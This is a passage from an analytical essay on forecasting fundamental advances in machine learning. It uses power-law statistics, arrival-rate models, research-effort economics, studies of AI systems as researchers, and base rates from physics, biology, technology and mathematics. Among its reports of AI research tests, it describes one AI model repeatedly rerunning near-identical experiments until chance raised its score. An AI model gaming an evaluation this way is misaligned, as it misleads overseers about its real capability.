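Record sizes can also be forecast directly from earlier sizes. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. They used 1,731 world records in 25 categories, far longer series than machine learning offers. The improvements shrank according to a power law:

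$$s_n \approx A\,n^{b}$$

Here $s_n$ is the typical size of the $n$th improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, and $b$ was about −0.93. The tenth improvement was therefore about 12% as large as the first, and the fiftieth about 3%.

When Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first ten records in each category, it predicted later improvements with an average error of 3.20%, against 3.33% for a forecast of no change. This test favored the model because it included only improvements known to have happened, so "no change" was always wrong. A fairer test combined the model with a forecast of when improvements would occur to predict the record eight weeks ahead. The error was 3.17%, against 3.99% for no change, a modest gain.

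The machine learning data covered 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021, and the longest series had only 14 results. The power-law model predicted the last improvement on each benchmark with an error of 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for assuming no change, but a model in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, at 17.3%. The data show diminishing returns but aren't enough to determine which formula describes them. Yin and Wang's later study doesn't settle the question, because it examines when records occur more than how large they are, and its AI results come from the same website.

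The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, provides a small later check. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the first ten record times, which fell from 45 minutes to 7.8 minutes. The nine improvements cut the time by 30%, 21%, 10%, 32%, 14%, 8%, 10%, 24% and 5%. *Aster* (2026) describes how Aster, an AI system that runs its own experiments, lowered a later record of 96.8 seconds by 1.6%. Two other AI systems had made improvements of 0.9% and 1.3%.

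The improvements shrank over the long run, but the fourth was the largest of the first nine and the eighth was the third largest. Size was also a poor guide to importance. The 21% improvement introduced Muon, a method for adjusting a network's weights that developers later used to train the large language model Kimi K2. Two bigger improvements came mostly from bundles of smaller design changes.

### Checking a power law against a lognormal

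A power law for how improvements shrink is different from a power law for how often each size occurs. Forecasts of rare, very large advances depend on the second kind. Its main rival is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. The two can look almost identical over the range of the data and then diverge sharply. In this example, they agree exactly on the chance of a gain above 10-fold and above 100-fold:

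| Size of gain | Power law | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10-fold | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| More than 100-fold | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| More than 1,000-fold | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 2,700 |
| More than 10,000-fold | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 200,000 |

The common shortcut of plotting frequency against size on logarithmic scales and looking for a straight line can give badly wrong estimates. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) generated 10,000 artificial values from a power law whose density falls as $x^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha = 2.5$. Fitting a line to an ordinary histogram gave an estimate of $\alpha$ of about 1.4.

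Their own procedure has three steps. The analyst estimates the smallest value at which the power law starts to hold, $x_{\min}$, and then the exponent:

$$\hat{\alpha} = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln (x_i / x_{\min})}$$

On the artificial data this gave 2.50. The next step is to estimate how often data drawn from a true power law would fit as poorly as the real data do, and to reject the power law if the answer is less than 10% of the time. The last step is to compare the probability of the data under the power law with their probability under alternatives such as the lognormal. If the ratio of the two probabilities isn't clearly different from 1, the data don't favour either distribution. Passing the second step alone is weak evidence for a power law, because the test can rarely reject any distribution when the sample is small.

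Samples of measured advances in machine learning are very small. The compute-equivalent gains measured for five advances were roughly 352, 10, 3.7, 2 and 2. Fitting a power law with $x_{\min}$ set to 2 gives an exponent of about 1.7, with a standard error of about 0.3. The uncertainty includes values on both sides of 2, and a power law with an exponent of 2 or below has an infinite mean. Five gains are therefore too few to tell whether the mean is finite, let alone to distinguish a power law from a lognormal.

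### When one jump dominates

The average of those five gains is 74, although four of the five are 10 or less. Without the Transformer, the average is 4.4. Using the Transformer's gain in small experiments, about 8, gives a five-gain average of 5.1. A forecaster who expects the next advance to bring a 74-fold gain is relying almost entirely on one extrapolated number. Clauset and colleagues make the same point with US towns and cities, whose average population of 8,226 in 2000 is a poor guide to the size of either a typical town or New York.

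The median of the five, 3.7, is a better guide to a typical advance, but it does not reflect the possibility of another advance as large as the Transformer. Giving the median along with the chance of exceeding a stated size is more informative. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that about one in fifty improvements on machine learning benchmarks is ten times larger than recent ones. The upper end of their 95% range for the next improvement is about 54 times the lower end.

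If one advance in ten matters as much as the other nine combined, the overall rate of advances is a poor guide to when the important one will arrive. At the wide list's rate of one advance a year, an advance that important would arrive about once a decade.

### The chance of an advance within five years

The simplest way to add clustering to a Poisson process is to let groups of advances, instead of single advances, arrive at random. Suppose advances come in pairs, close together in time, and the average rate is still 0.3 advances a year. Pairs then arrive at 0.15 a year, and the chance of at least one advance in five years is $1 - e^{-0.75}$, or 53%, compared with 78% when advances arrive singly.

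| Advances in five years | Poisson process | Advances in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 78% | 53% |
| At least two | 44% | 53% |
| At least four | 7% | 17% |

Clustering makes it more likely that five years will bring no advances, and also more likely that they will bring several. It therefore lowers the five-year forecast of someone who thinks AGI is one advance away and raises that of someone who thinks it is two away. If advances come in pairs, the variance-to-mean ratio is 2, the same as the wide list's ratio in five-year blocks, though the list's unevenness could easily be due to chance. Groups of three would lower the chance of at least one advance in five years to 39%.

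Yin and Wang's model also takes account of how long ago the last advance came. Let $n$ be the time since the search began and $Q$ the time since the last record. The chance of waiting longer than $w$ is approximately

$$\Pr(W > w) \approx \frac{n}{n+w} \times \frac{Q}{Q+w}$$

The first factor is the chance that no reset succeeds in that time, and the second is the chance that no refinement does. The second factor has the same form as Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule, except that time is measured from the most recent record.

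Applying this to the middle list requires counting years instead of attempts, which assumes constant effort. The search starts in 2005, and the last advance, reasoning models, came at the end of 2024, so by the end of 2026 $n$ is 22 and $Q$ is 2. The chance of no advance in the next five years is 22/27 × 2/7, or 23%, so the chance of at least one is 77%. The table shows how this would change if a quiet period continued. The unknown-rate column uses the Jeffreys prior.

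| Years since the last advance | Poisson, rate known to be 0.3 | Poisson, rate unknown | Resets and refinements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 75% | 87% |
| 2 | 78% | 74% | 77% |
| 5 | 78% | 69% | 58% |
| 10 | 78% | 63% | 43% |

The models give nearly the same estimate for late 2026 only because the last listed advance was about two years ago. If the field has not yet recognised an advance from 2025 or 2026, $Q$ is too large and the clustered estimate is too low.

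It is also debatable whether fundamental advances behave like refinements. If they are resets, only the first factor applies, and the five-year chance falls to 5/27, or 19%. That is hard to reconcile with the six records observed in twenty years, because one independent draw a year would produce only 3.6 on average. Growing research effort could explain the difference, and would also raise the five-year chance above 19%.

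The gaps in the middle list are unusually regular, so it doesn't support clustering. The evidence for clustering comes from records in other datasets and from the weak clustering that Silverberg and Verspagen found in basic innovations. A forecaster could reasonably put the chance of at least one advance in the next five years between 53% and 78%, and should lower that estimate faster than a Poisson model would if the next few years bring no advances.

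## Adjusting the rate for research effort and AI researchers

The arrival rate λ is the number of advances per calendar year, but a year of machine learning research now contains far more work than it did in 2005. NeurIPS submissions grew from 3,240 in 2017 to 21,575 in 2025, doubling about every three years. Research effort means the people, AI systems and computing power devoted to finding new methods. Submissions are only a rough guide to it because companies keep much of their work secret.

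### Advances per unit of effort

Suppose research effort started at one unit a year at the beginning of 2005 and doubled every three years. The twenty years to the end of 2024 would then total about 435 units, and six advances in that time is one for every 73 units. By the end of 2024, the field is putting in about 102 units a year. If an advance still takes 73 units, λ has risen to 1.4 a year, and the expected number of advances over the next five years is about 13, compared with 1.5 at a constant rate of 0.3 a year.

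The middle list gives some reason to doubt this. If every advance took the same effort, the list would have about half an advance in the first ten years, which account for only 9% of the effort, but it has two. It would have three in 2022 to 2024, which account for half of the effort, but it has one. Each mismatch alone would arise by chance about 10% of the time. Slow recognition may explain the shortage of recent advances, but later advances may also take more work.

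The adjusted rate depends heavily on the unit of effort. The computing power of the largest training runs has recently grown fivefold a year, a pace that would increase it nearly ten-million-fold in ten years. Advances per unit of computing power must therefore have collapsed, while advances per researcher have fallen much less.

### The ideas equation

Economists describe this relationship with an equation that Paul Romer introduced in 1990 and Charles Jones generalised in 1995:

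$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,E^{p}A^{\phi}$$

Here $A$ is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive they make people or machines, $E$ is research effort and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $p$ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. With $p = 0.5$, doubling the effort produces only 41% more ideas. The exponent $\phi$ is positive if past ideas help researchers find new ones and negative if they leave only harder problems.

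If every advance multiplies $A$ by the same factor, the arrival rate is proportional to the percentage growth of $A$:

$$\lambda \propto \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,E^{p}A^{\phi-1}$$

When $\phi$ is below 1, λ falls as ideas accumulate unless effort grows. With $p = 1$, each advance takes a fixed multiple of the effort the last one took. The table shows the long-run results if effort doubles every three years.

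| Effort for each advance, compared with the last | Wait between advances | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.8 years | 0.57 |
| 2 times | 3 years | 0.33 |
| 2.16 times | 3.3 years | 0.30 |
| 4 times | 6 years | 0.17 |

A steady 0.3 advances a year is compatible with fast-growing effort if each advance takes about 2.16 times as much work as the last. But in that case the rate stays steady only while effort keeps growing. If effort levelled off just after an advance, the next three would take about 5, 11 and 23 years.

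### Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) tested the equation in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They defined research productivity as the percentage growth of an output divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

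Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 35% growth a year. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. There were about 21 doublings, so each took roughly 14% more research than the one before. For the whole US economy, they found that research productivity had fallen 41-fold since the 1930s.

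The main objection is to measuring output by percentage growth. Each doubling of a chip's transistors adds more transistors than all earlier doublings combined, so in absolute terms chip researchers have become far more productive. In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon argues that productivity in the wider economy grows by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. If Philippon is right, some of the measured decline in research productivity occurs because constant percentage growth requires ever larger absolute improvements. Percentages suit machine learning fairly well, though, because a method that halves the computing power needed for a task is as useful to a large developer as to a small one.

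The measure of effort is rough too, since a chip company's research budget also pays for work that has little to do with fitting more transistors on a chip. A more serious problem for forecasting fundamental advances is that transistor density is a single line of research that engineers have refined for half a century. Fundamental advances often start new lines, where easy improvements are still available. The 14% figure may therefore describe refinement better than the search for advances like the Transformer.

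### A steady number of highly disruptive papers

Wu and colleagues list a study of 41 million papers in which the share with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly stable over that period, although the total published each year grew many times over. In another study they list, of 1.09 million social science papers, growth in disruptive papers was flat after 2007 while consolidating papers multiplied.

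One explanation is that problems have become harder, so a growing workforce produces a constant number of breakthroughs. Another is that a field can absorb only a limited number of new directions at once. *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (Johan Chu and James Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations and found evidence for such a limit. When a field publishes more papers in a year, citations concentrate more heavily on works that are already highly cited, and new papers are less likely to become highly cited themselves.

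If harder problems are the explanation, a large increase in effort from AI researchers should produce more advances. If limited attention is the explanation, most of the additional papers will go unread unless AI systems also help people find the good ones. A company that tests thousands of ideas internally could avoid this limit, because benchmark scores don't depend on whether anyone has read about an idea.

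The number may also be less constant than it looks, because missing references inflate the early counts and longer reference lists lower recent scores. Both effects could hide real growth.

### AI systems as researchers

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best direct measurement of AI as a researcher. It separated the choice of experiments from the programming. A model or a human expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coder ran the experiments for everyone. Each run had 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used in AI research. The eight tasks included choosing training data and fine-tuning models. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, and the best of their attempts was the benchmark.

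Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores with 2.3 times less computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. But the final scores, regardless of how quickly the models reached them, doubled every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration.

Clear feedback seems to have helped the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by half or more. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts never attempted this harder version.

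METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar difference between kinds of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report rapid improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research. Some of these are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

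Models are also weaker than people at judging proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested them on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals that experienced researchers had compared. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for another human researcher. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated broad directions well but specific approaches badly. This tests conformity as much as judgement, since a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score poorly.

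### Whether research has already sped up

For a forecast, it matters more whether this help has changed the pace of progress inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study of this. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

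The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the attribution to AI. The result still surprised people who had published forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret it as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November 2026 below 4%.

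Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in October, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still required a human to steer or contribute. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its own successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported.

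These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Google's index could have risen steadily while AI help offset growing difficulty, and the interview came after several more model releases. Companies also have commercial reasons to describe their progress favourably. METR's estimate deserves more weight than either statement from Google, but it covers one company for one year.

### Does computing power limit automated research?

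Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. If every idea needs a large experiment, ten times as much AI labour will mostly produce a longer queue. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Giving labour $L$ and computing power $C$ equal weight, effective research effort is

$$E = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

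When σ is below 1, extra labour can raise effective effort only up to a limit. With σ = 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double it. When σ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their two models gave contradictory answers. The basic model gave 2.58, which implies that labour could easily replace computing power. The second model assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, and gave about zero, which implies that labour could hardly replace computing power. Data on four companies over ten years are not enough to decide between the two models.

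Barnett's catalogue of innovations favours the optimistic answer. Barnett estimated that developers could have made about half of them with no more computing power than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. But that count weights small and large innovations equally, and small experiments would have greatly understated the benefits of the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling.

The acceleration at Anthropic is evidence against the strictest bottleneck, if METR has attributed it correctly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the extra labour it implies. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling the total pace through algorithms alone requires them to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about AI's share. If labour and computing power matter equally and σ is 1, effective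 effort grows with the square root of labour when computing power is fixed. Labour must then rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic's staff report a gain of about 12 times, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Work other than coding also limits the gain. In a discussion of an estimate by Thomas Kwa of METR, one participant noted that if half the work is not coding and nothing can replace it, even infinitely fast coding only doubles output. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public cannot see the evidence most relevant to this dispute.

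The next table applies a one-off tenfold increase in labour to the middle list. Effort otherwise keeps doubling every three years, and each advance still takes 2.16 times as much effort as the last.

| σ | Increase in effective effort | λ at first | Expected advances in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 1.4 | 3.1 |

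Even under the most favourable estimate, the five-year count only about doubles, because the extra effort soon reaches harder problems. Continued growth in AI labour would matter more than a single jump. If effective effort doubled every year instead of every three years, advances would eventually arrive every 1.1 years under the same assumptions.

Better choice of experiments could ease the bottleneck, because a researcher who needs half as many experiments has in effect twice the computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn add this effect to the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In that model, progress becomes self-sustaining if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by more than about 17%, but AI's help with other research work raises it by about 9% per point. Including the choice of experiments takes the total past the threshold for most plausible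 settings, but only if AI directs all the research. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers and experiments take more than about 30%, progress is not self-sustaining. The calculation also assumes that results from one chip apply to experiments on thousands.

### Faster refinement and new ideas

More effort raises the rate of fundamental advances only if some of it goes into finding them. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final solutions. Most tuned or combined known methods, some changed a component, and none contained a structural component that was new to the literature. They also found none in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts' solutions contained none either. Forty hours on one chip is probably too little for anyone to invent much, so the result doesn't show that AI is worse at inventing than people are.

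In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test that allowed more room for invention. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each to find a training technique as good as one published after the models' training data ended. Sol appears to have copied earlier methods, and it achieved 15% of the published technique's gain after they adjusted for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved none of the gain and repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. This is one task, and newer models are stronger, but the published technique is a much smaller advance than anything on the middle list.

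In Yin and Wang's terms, current AI systems mainly add refinements, and it is unclear how many resets they add. Suppose AI systems triple the rate of advances on the wide list, except for the two that are also on the strict list. The wide rate rises from 1 to 2.8 a year, while the strict rate stays at 0.1. Someone who thinks AGI needs one more advance on the scale of the Transformer should then expect to wait as long as before.

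Refinement can still lead to fundamental advances. Diffusion models existed for five years before researchers made them work well, and AI systems could test many neglected ideas of that kind with little effort. AI has also proved long-standing mathematical conjectures, so it can produce original results where a computer can check the answer. A computer can't check the choice of a new direction for machine learning in this way, and confirming a good choice may take years and a very large training run. A forecaster should therefore raise the rate for the wide list now, raise the middle rate by less, and leave the strict rate close to its historical value until an AI system produces an advance of that size.

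## Borrowing base rates from physics, biology and mathematics

Machine learning's own history contains six advances, or two on the strict list. Older sciences have longer records, so a forecaster can work out how often physics or molecular biology produced a result that changed the field and compare that rate with machine learning's. But there are many historical periods to choose from, and someone who has already decided that AGI is close, or far away, can nearly always find one that supports that view.

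A procedure fixed in advance limits this:

1. Choose the reference class, including its start and end dates, before working out its rate.
2. Match the grade of advance. A count of Nobel Prizes won't do, because, like conference awards, they come almost every year by design.
3. Match the age and size of the field. Quantum theory in the 1920s was the work of a small community, unlike machine learning today.
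4. Work out the rate for several classes and report all of them, including the inconvenient ones.

The first step is hard to carry out honestly, because anyone who knows some history of science knows roughly how productive the famous periods were. A mechanical rule helps, such as taking the whole twentieth century for each field.

### How scientists rank past discoveries

Patrick Collison, a technology entrepreneur, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, compared the decades directly for a 2018 essay in *The Atlantic*. They asked scientists which of two Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field was more important. A physicist might have to choose between the neutron and the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. According to passages in Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, 93 physicists from leading departments judged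 1,370 pairs, or about 15 each. Nanopolitan (2018) notes that Collison and Nielsen assigned each discovery to the decade it was made, not the decade of the prize. A decade's score was the chance that a random discovery from it would be judged more important than a random discovery from another decade.

Physicists rated discoveries from the 1910s through the 1930s above those from later decades. They also gave low ratings to the first decade of the century, partly because its discoveries included a better way of lighting lighthouses. Clancy's *Science is getting harder* reports that in chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century were rated above those from the first half, with no obvious trend within the second half.

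These scores can't give an arrival rate, because they measure the quality of a typical prize-winning discovery, not the number of discoveries. A decade with one great discovery would score higher than one with five great discoveries and five ordinary ones.

The survey also depends on the committee's choices. It stops at the end of the 1980s because only three physics discoveries made since 1990 had won by 2018, according to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018). Collison and Nielsen thought the shortage was a bad sign, but a backlog of older work could also explain it. Clancy doubts that a backlog fully explains it, since about half of prizes still go to work from the previous twenty years. Discoveries from the 1980s didn't stand out in the survey, even though many more scientists were working by then and the committee had more to choose from.

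Hindsight probably isn't the main reason for the result in physics. It could also favour the 1920s, because physicists learn quantum mechanics as students and have seen a century of its consequences, but old discoveries in chemistry and medicine had the same advantage and scored worse than newer ones. The useful finding for forecasters is that physics peaked, while chemistry and medicine had not by the 1980s.

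### Counting advances in two fertile periods

To get a rate, an analyst has to list discoveries and count them. The lists below include a result if it started a line of research that many groups followed, which is roughly the standard used for the middle list for machine learning.

| Quantum physics, 1900–1930 | Molecular biology, 1944–1975 |
|---|---|
| 1900: Planck's energy quanta | 1944: evidence that genes are made of DNA |
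| 1905: Einstein's light quanta | 1953: the double helix |
| 1913: Bohr's model of the atom | 1961: how cells switch genes on and off |
| 1924: de Broglie's matter waves | 1961: the first "word" of the genetic code |
| 1925–1926: quantum mechanics | 1970: reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA |
| 1928: Dirac's equation for the electron | 1972: recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms |
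| | 1975: monoclonal antibodies |

Six advances in 31 years give quantum physics a rate of 0.19 a year, and seven in 32 years give molecular biology 0.22. Both are a bit below machine learning's 0.3, but the difference could easily be due to chance. These lists are as debatable as the ones for machine learning. Someone could reasonably add the discovery of the atomic nucleus in 1911 to the physics list. A strict standard might leave only quantum mechanics on it, which would give 0.03 a year.

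Historians remember both periods because they were fertile, and this selection effect matters more than any single entry. If the lists ran to 2020, physics might add a workable theory of how light and electrons interact (1948), quarks (1964), a unified theory of two of the fundamental forces (1967) and the theory of the force that binds quarks (1973). Biology might add DNA sequencing and split genes (both 1977), the polymerase chain reaction for copying DNA (1985), RNA interference (1998), CRISPR gene editing (2012) and accurate prediction of protein structures (2020).

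| Choice of period | Quantum physics | Molecular biology |
|---|---|---|
| Best few years | 0.60 a year (1924–1928) | 0.50 a year (1970–1975) |
| Fertile period | 0.19 a year (1900–1930) | 0.22 a year (1944–1975) |
| Through 2020 | 0.08 a year (1900–2020) | 0.17 a year (1944–2020) |

The choice of dates changes the physics rate about sevenfold and the biology rate threefold. Some periods can have more advances than others by chance alone. Suppose advances arrive at random, at a constant average rate of 0.1 a year for 120 years, so that each 30-year block has three on average. The block with the most advances will have 4.8 on average, so an analyst who picks it will overstate the rate by about 60%.

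The obvious remedy, using the long-run rate, conflicts with the advice to match the age of the field. Deep learning is young, and young fields may well be more productive. A fair comparison would take the first thirty years of many fields, including those that began with excitement and then faded, such as catastrophe theory in mathematics. Nobody seems to have compiled such a list. The years 2005 to 2024 were also a fertile period in AI research, and forecasters study them for that reason.

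A rough rate for all of basic science avoids the choice of period. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) skimmed a list of scientific advances and thought that about 70 from the twentieth century were on the level of high-temperature superconductors, or about 0.7 a year. If ten fields shared these advances equally, each would have about 0.07 a year, close to the long-run rate for quantum physics. Skimming a list gives only weak evidence, and the number of fields is a guess.

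### Sudden jumps in technology

Machine learning is in some ways more like a technology than a science, so the history of inventions is another possible source of base rates. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends, including the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

The researchers measured a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now 800. At the previous pace, the 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. They also judged whether each jump was clearly outside the earlier trend or might just be noise.

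| Size of jump | Number of jumps | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 of 38 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| At least 100 years, and clearly outside the earlier trend | 14 | 12 of 38 |

Only ten events produced the 14 large, clear jumps, because one event can break several trends. The events include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons.

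The share of trends with a large, clear jump, 32%, is probably much too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts (2019) was deliberately looking for jumps. The team gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. It had no formal procedure for choosing among them, so it treats the 32% as an upper bound at best. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that a third of these would meet the stricter standard, or 8% of the total.

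The rate per year is much lower. The average trend had 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, or one every thousand years, though that figure is low partly because of long ancient records with few data points.

But a hundred-year jump is too high a threshold for this purpose. AlexNet was not even a ten-year jump, although the contest had only two earlier years of results to compare it with. Computer chess had no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. The Transformer would also fall far short of a hundred years. Its estimated 352-fold reduction in computing power at 2023 scale equals about 8 years of progress at the 2.1-fold yearly improvement estimated for language models, or about 28 years if that rate excludes the Transformer's own contribution. At 2.1-fold a year, a hundred-year jump would have to reduce the computing power needed by a factor of about 10³². A very important advance in a fast-moving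 field can therefore be only a small jump by this measure.

The case studies are more useful for showing how jumps happen. Aircraft improved gradually after the first powered flight in 1903, but this had no effect on the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. One did in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. A machine learning method could make a similar jump after years of gradual improvement, once it works well enough to replace the standard one.

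Grace also noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, an advance may change the pace of later progress as well as adding to the total.

### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics has the cleanest dates, because someone states a conjecture in one year and someone else proves or disproves it in another. In 2010, *New Scientist* used 18 solved problems to estimate a 50% chance that mathematicians would settle P versus NP by 2024. P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. Readers objected that the method left out unsolved problems.

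Leaving out conjectures that are still open makes the wait for a proof look far too short. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures proved since 1960. The first four took 60, 78, 8 and 24 years, an average of 42.5. The table excludes conjectures that remain unproved, even those that have been open for two centuries.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, dated 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which 60 were solved and 84 were open. They found that the number of conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, close to the growth of the world's population. This growth adds a second bias, because most conjectures are recent and haven't had time to wait long. If $f(\tau)$ is the true distribution of waits and new conjectures grow at rate $a$, the distribution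 among solved conjectures is

$$P(\tau) \propto e^{-a\tau} f(\tau)$$

With $a = 0.02$ and a true average wait of 100 years, the solved conjectures would show an average of only about 33.

After allowing for growth in the number of mathematicians, Hisano and Sornette found that the data fitted a constant 1% chance of a solution each year about as well as any more complicated model. This implies an average wait of 100 years. But three other distributions fitted nearly as well, and the list probably omitted many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to solve. Hisano and Sornette also warn that the rate may not be stable, because the number of mathematicians has grown so much.

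They nevertheless gave a 41% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024, which seems to be a mistake. A 1% yearly rate gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. By 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 of those years, and with a constant rate, the time already passed doesn't change the chance of a solution in later years. The chance for the remaining twelve years was about 11%, and the problem was still open at the end of 2024.

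The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to follow patients who may outlive a study, makes use of the open conjectures directly:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $S(t)$ is the share of conjectures still open $t$ years after they were posed, $d_i$ is the number solved at age $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number that had reached that age unsolved. A conjecture posed 40 years ago and still open counts toward $n_i$ up to age 40 and then drops out.

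*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which Bergal wrote for AI Impacts, applied this to another Wikipedia list and fitted a half-life of 117 years. A half-life is shorter than an average wait, which here is about 169 years, or a 0.6% chance of a solution each year, so the two studies disagree more than they appear to. Fame distorts both lists. People may remember an old conjecture mainly because somebody solved it, and a conjecture may become famous because nobody could solve it.

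### The test in 2026

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it with separate computer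 checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

The two conjectures had been open for 80 and 167 years. At a rate of 1% a year, each would have had a 1% chance of being solved in 2026. But nobody had singled out these two in advance, and many others were also open. With 84 open conjectures, the same rate gives an expected 0.84 solutions a year and a 21% chance of at least two. Two famous results in one year are therefore not surprising enough to reject the old rate.

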